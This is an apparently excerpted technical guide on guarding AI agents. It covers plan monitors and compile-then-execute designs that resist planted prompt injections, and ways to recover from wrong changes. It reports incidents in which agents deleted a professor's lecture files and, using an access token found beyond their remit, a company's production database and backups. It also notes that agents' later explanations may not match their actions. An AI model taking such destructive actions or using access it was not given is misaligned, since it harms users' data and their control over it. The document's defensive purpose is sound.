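He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file work. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while every alternative they tested allowed violations. Agents using Soteria also did more useful work. With Claude Opus 4.6, they completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost roughly two to seven times as much as an unguarded agent because it wrote a new plan at each turn of the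 conversation.

Most of the safety improvement came from the monitor. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, agents broke 13 rules with an unchecked plan, 10 with a verified plan, and none after He and colleagues added the monitor. Verification alone wasn't enough because the model could depart from its plan, and some plans never passed every test. Writing the rules took a few hours for each collection of tasks. While reviewing the results, He and colleagues also corrected errors in the rules and added missing ones, so the result of no violations is based on the revised rules.

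### When the plan depends on an unread letter

How far a verifier can check a plan in advance depends on how much the user's request leaves to the letter:

| Request | Checking the plan first | Staging the changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Move my appointment to 18 March and tell the clinic" | Covers every step | Keeps the calendar and the email together if sending fails |
| "Move it to the date in the clinic's letter" | Covers every step, but with the date left blank | Lets the runtime compare the actual date with the letter |
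| "Do what the clinic's letter asks" | Covers only the requests that the plan foresaw | Lets the agent read the letter first, then checks what it proposes |

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that requests of the last kind are rare. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a test that uses copies of websites such as shops and forums, and judged that an agent could do 81% of them with a fixed program. The other 19% also needed a model to interpret text along the way, but none needed a new plan. These figures assume that every website offers a complete set of tools, and one forum's existing tools supported only a third of its tasks. WebArena also has no private mailbox, and Piet and colleagues say that a fixed program can't handle a request to complete every action item in a user's email.

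Some of the same researchers have since built such an agent, Baya. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, while an agent that had the same tools but chose each step as it went completed 66.7%. No planted instruction diverted Baya, whereas 16.2% of attacks on the other agent succeeded. Baya was slower, taking about 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the other agent. To give Baya its tools, Chow and colleagues had to write a complete interface for each website by hand, and they don't try to stop an attacker from changing a value, such as the date in a letter.

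Staging handles an open-ended request better because nobody has to know in advance what the letter contains. However, the model reads the letter before choosing its actions, so a forged letter can lead it to propose a harmful change that satisfies every rule.

*Trident* describes a compromise in which a planning model chooses the actions but never reads the letter. As in FIDES, a second model can read the letter and answer questions by choosing from a fixed list. The runtime adds up how much information all the answers and error messages could carry. If that total is capped at 10 bits, the letter can steer the agent into at most 2^10, or 1,024, different courses of action, however an attacker words it. The permissions can also contain blanks. For example, a rule might allow one email to an address that is filled in from the user's contacts, never from the letter.

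Trident's developers tested it on 45 tasks that required reading untrusted text. Under attack, it completed 54% to 74% of them, depending on the model, and on average completed more than any other defence they tried. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the exceptions. If the clinic's letter asks for something that no rule anticipated, such as stopping bisoprolol before a test, the runtime can hold the change and ask the user.

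## Recovering from a wrong change

Some wrong changes get past every check. In the example, the model left out the clinic's condition about blood pressure, and the runtime saved a bisoprolol dose of 5 mg starting today. Whether the user can restore the earlier dose of 2.5 mg depends on what the runtime kept before the mistake.

### What each method can reverse

| Method | What it does | What it can reverse | Where it falls short |
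|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Keeps every earlier version of a record | A false or altered entry | Deleting the record may delete its history |
| Delayed deletion | Hides a deleted record and erases it only after a set time | A deletion that someone notices in time | Doesn't help with a wrong value |
| Backup | Stores a separate copy of everything at intervals | Widespread damage | Restoring it discards later changes |
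| Audit log | Records who changed what, when and why | Nothing by itself, but it shows what to reverse | Misses actions that bypass the runtime |
| Compensating action | Counteracts an effect outside the system | A wrong booking, or a false statement in an email | Depends on other people and services |

None of these methods reverses a disclosure. If the assistant emails the user's manager about the atrial fibrillation, the runtime has no control over the manager's mailbox or what the manager remembers. A compensating action can sometimes make leaked information useless, as when a bank replaces a card number, but nobody can replace a diagnosis. A second email asking the manager to ignore the first may only draw attention to it.

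When an agent reads more than it should, the mistake is partly reversible. If it has opened a therapist's messages, the runtime can delete the summaries and memories made from them. This helps as long as nothing has left the system, so developers should be stricter about outgoing messages than about edits to the user's own records.

### The deleted lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. Baude wrote on X that Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and the current syllabus while he was at lunch (quoted in Karpenko, 2026, *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*).

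According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude found a wrong page reference but failed to correct it, and instead deleted the autumn 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Claude reported this before Baude had noticed. It said it hadn't yet tried to repair the damage, and asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. In another message, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, it blamed "my own carelessness".

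Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps a folder identical on a user's devices and the company's servers. Such a service normally copies deletions too, so a second copy alone would not have been enough. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that Baude could restore the files because Dropbox also keeps a version history.

The cause is still unclear. Nobody has disclosed which Claude model or app Baude used, and neither Cross nor Sina reports a reply from Anthropic. Cross writes that the version history was well outside Claude's reach, but that is hard to confirm without knowing which app was used. An agent that controlled Baude's browser, for example, might have been able to open the Dropbox website and permanently erase the deleted files.

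### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, an agent came closer to destroying the recovery copies as well. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent did this on 24 April with a single call to Railway, which hosted the data, and it took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

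According to Railway's account, which Abdelwahab relays in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer while trying to fix an unrelated problem. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a database that a person deleted in its dashboard. It erased the database at once if a program requested the deletion through its API, the interface for software, so users had less protection from an agent's mistake than from their own.

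Another Railway customer had the same problem as PocketOS after losing a database on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery period did not apply to deletions through the API.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and that Crane at first believed three months of reservations were gone. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at a separate site. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back, and says the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing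 data deleted through the API, and also delays deleting backups.

Both cases ended well because a copy survived. Baude could restore the files without help, but Crane had to wait for Railway to restore the database from copies that PocketOS did not control.

### Keeping the recovery copy out of the agent's reach

The agent should not be able to delete the recovery copy with any credential it can reach, including ones nobody meant it to use, such as the token Cursor's agent found.

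An agent can also delete a copy indirectly, by deleting whatever contains it. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume (a unit of storage) deletes all its backups. Claude Code deleted the developer Alexey Grigorev's recovery snapshots along with two and a half years of records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. After the September deletion of 48,218 files, Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents needed to restore those files were gone, InternetUA reports.

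The cardiology assistant's token could let it mark a calendar entry as deleted but not erase it. A separate program with its own credentials would erase marked entries after a waiting period. The user would have to sign in again to erase marked entries early, shorten the waiting period or close the account. Developers can test this by trying to destroy a recovery copy with every credential on the agent's machine.

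Records that nobody can replace need this protection most. The clinic can resend its letter, but family photos may have no other source. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes how a developer's attempt to tidy a computer with Claude Cowork erased such photos.

Restoring the wrong backup can also do damage. Railway restores a backup to a new volume, lets the customer review the switch before it takes effect, and keeps the old volume, so the customer can go back if the restored data turn out to be worse.

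### GoEX: act first, check afterwards

If an agent's actions are easy to reverse, users may not need to approve each one. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. They proposed letting an agent act first and having the user check the result, with two protections.

One way to recover from a wrong change is to undo it. A runtime that fully controls the storage, as with files or a database, can keep earlier versions. With a service such as Gmail, it can save a local copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, *damage confinement* limits the worst that can happen. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

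Checking a change afterwards works well for a calendar entry, which the user can judge at a glance, but less well for a message. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but deleting it doesn't help if someone has already read it. They also warn that feedback may arrive after other work depends on the mistake.

Later systems address parts of this problem. Atomix and Cordon hold messages back, so fewer mistakes need reversing. AgentRewind restores an agent's files, and Mnemosyne's log keeps both the error and its correction.

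### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

To save storage, Patil and colleagues suggested grouping actions between save points and undoing only those within a chosen scope. Going back to a save point can still discard good work. Suppose the user adds a note to the bisoprolol entry after the assistant has saved the wrong dose. Restoring the old version would remove the note, whereas a *selective undo* reverses only the assistant's change:

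| Version | Saved by | Dose | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | User | 2.5 mg | None |
| 24 | Assistant | 5 mg | None |
| 25 | User | 5 mg | "Take with breakfast" |
| 26 | Undo | 2.5 mg | "Take with breakfast" |

The procedure is short:

```
for each field that the agent changed in version 24:

    if nobody has changed that field since:
        restore its value from version 23
    otherwise:
        ask user

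leave every other field as it is
save the result as a new version
```

If the cardiologist has since changed the dose to 3.75 mg, the runtime prompts the user instead of restoring 2.5 mg. The undo should also pass the usual permission and version checks, since someone could edit the entry while the undo is running.

An undo restores the previous value, which isn't always the right one. If the letter had prescribed 5 mg and the assistant had saved 50 mg, undoing the change would bring back the old dose of 2.5 mg, and somebody would still have to enter 5 mg.

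Other records may depend on the mistake. The assistant may have set a daily reminder to take 5 mg, or ordered more tablets from the pharmacy. If the runtime recorded which changes relied on the dose, it can find the reminder and correct it. The order has already left the system, so the assistant has to ask the pharmacy to cancel it (a compensating action). To prepare for this, the runtime can save the order number when it places the order. It should also check the cancellation message like any other outgoing message, because a careless explanation could reveal more personal data than the original order did.

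### What the log should record

To reverse the right change, the user or the runtime first has to find it. A log entry for the wrong dose might look like this:

```
record    bisoprolol entry, version 23 → 24
change    dose: 2.5 mg → 5 mg
made by   the assistant, in the user's session
request   message 12 of the conversation
source    clinic's letter, sentence 4
checks    all passed
```

The request and the source show why the change happened. The user can open sentence 4 of the letter and see the condition the model left out. If the same letter led to other changes, searching the log will find those too.

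The runtime should log each call as it carries it out, and the agent should not be able to edit the log. A model's later explanation is not a substitute for this log. Mallett quotes the PocketOS agent's statement that it deleted the database to "fix" a credential mismatch, but a model writes such a statement after the event and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the action. In Baude's case, the published list of deleted files comes from Claude's own message. A runtime log would have let Baude check that list against the actual deletions.

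### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

Baude learned of the deletion after lunch, and an outage is hard for a company to miss. A wrong dose may go unnoticed until the next repeat prescription, perhaps three months later. A 48-hour delay would be far too short to catch that mistake, and could even end while someone is away for the weekend.

Backups have a similar limit, because a backup made after the error contains the error. A backup from before it is certain to exist only for this long:

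```
safe period = time each backup is kept − time between backups
```

For Railway's three schedules, this gives:

| Schedule | Time each backup is kept | Safe period | The backup may be older than the error by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days |

With all three schedules running, someone who discovers an error after 70 days might not find a clean backup, and after 90 days none will be left. A version history has no such gaps because it keeps the value from just before each change for as long as the developer chooses.

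The assistant can shorten the wait by sending the user a weekly list of its changes, with the old and new values side by side. It can also compare the medication list with the pharmacy's record whenever the user collects a prescription. This check could catch the wrong dose even if the user never reads the weekly list.

### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Patil and colleagues worried about the memory and computing power needed to keep many versions. A system can keep its storage needs modest by saving only the differences between copies, as Railway does. The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because every old version is another copy for an intruder to find and may contain what the user wanted to erase, as the history table in mem0 did.

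Logs have the same problem. The entry above refers to the letter by sentence number instead of copying the text, so deleting the letter also removes the condition and diagnosis from view. But "bisoprolol" and "5 mg" still suggest a heart problem, so the log needs the same access limits as the medication list.

How long to keep old versions should depend on how long a mistake could go unnoticed. A previous medication dose may be worth keeping for a year, while a deleted newsletter is hardly worth keeping for a month. Users should be able to override these periods. The runtime should delay an agent's deletions and keep them reversible, but a user who wants to erase a diagnosis wants it permanently removed. The runtime can hide the record immediately, show when the last copy will be deleted, and let the user choose an earlier date after signing in again.

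Destroying encryption keys, as Linera does, can make the final deletion more reliable. The agent must not be able to destroy these keys, because it could then erase a record and all its recovery copies at once.
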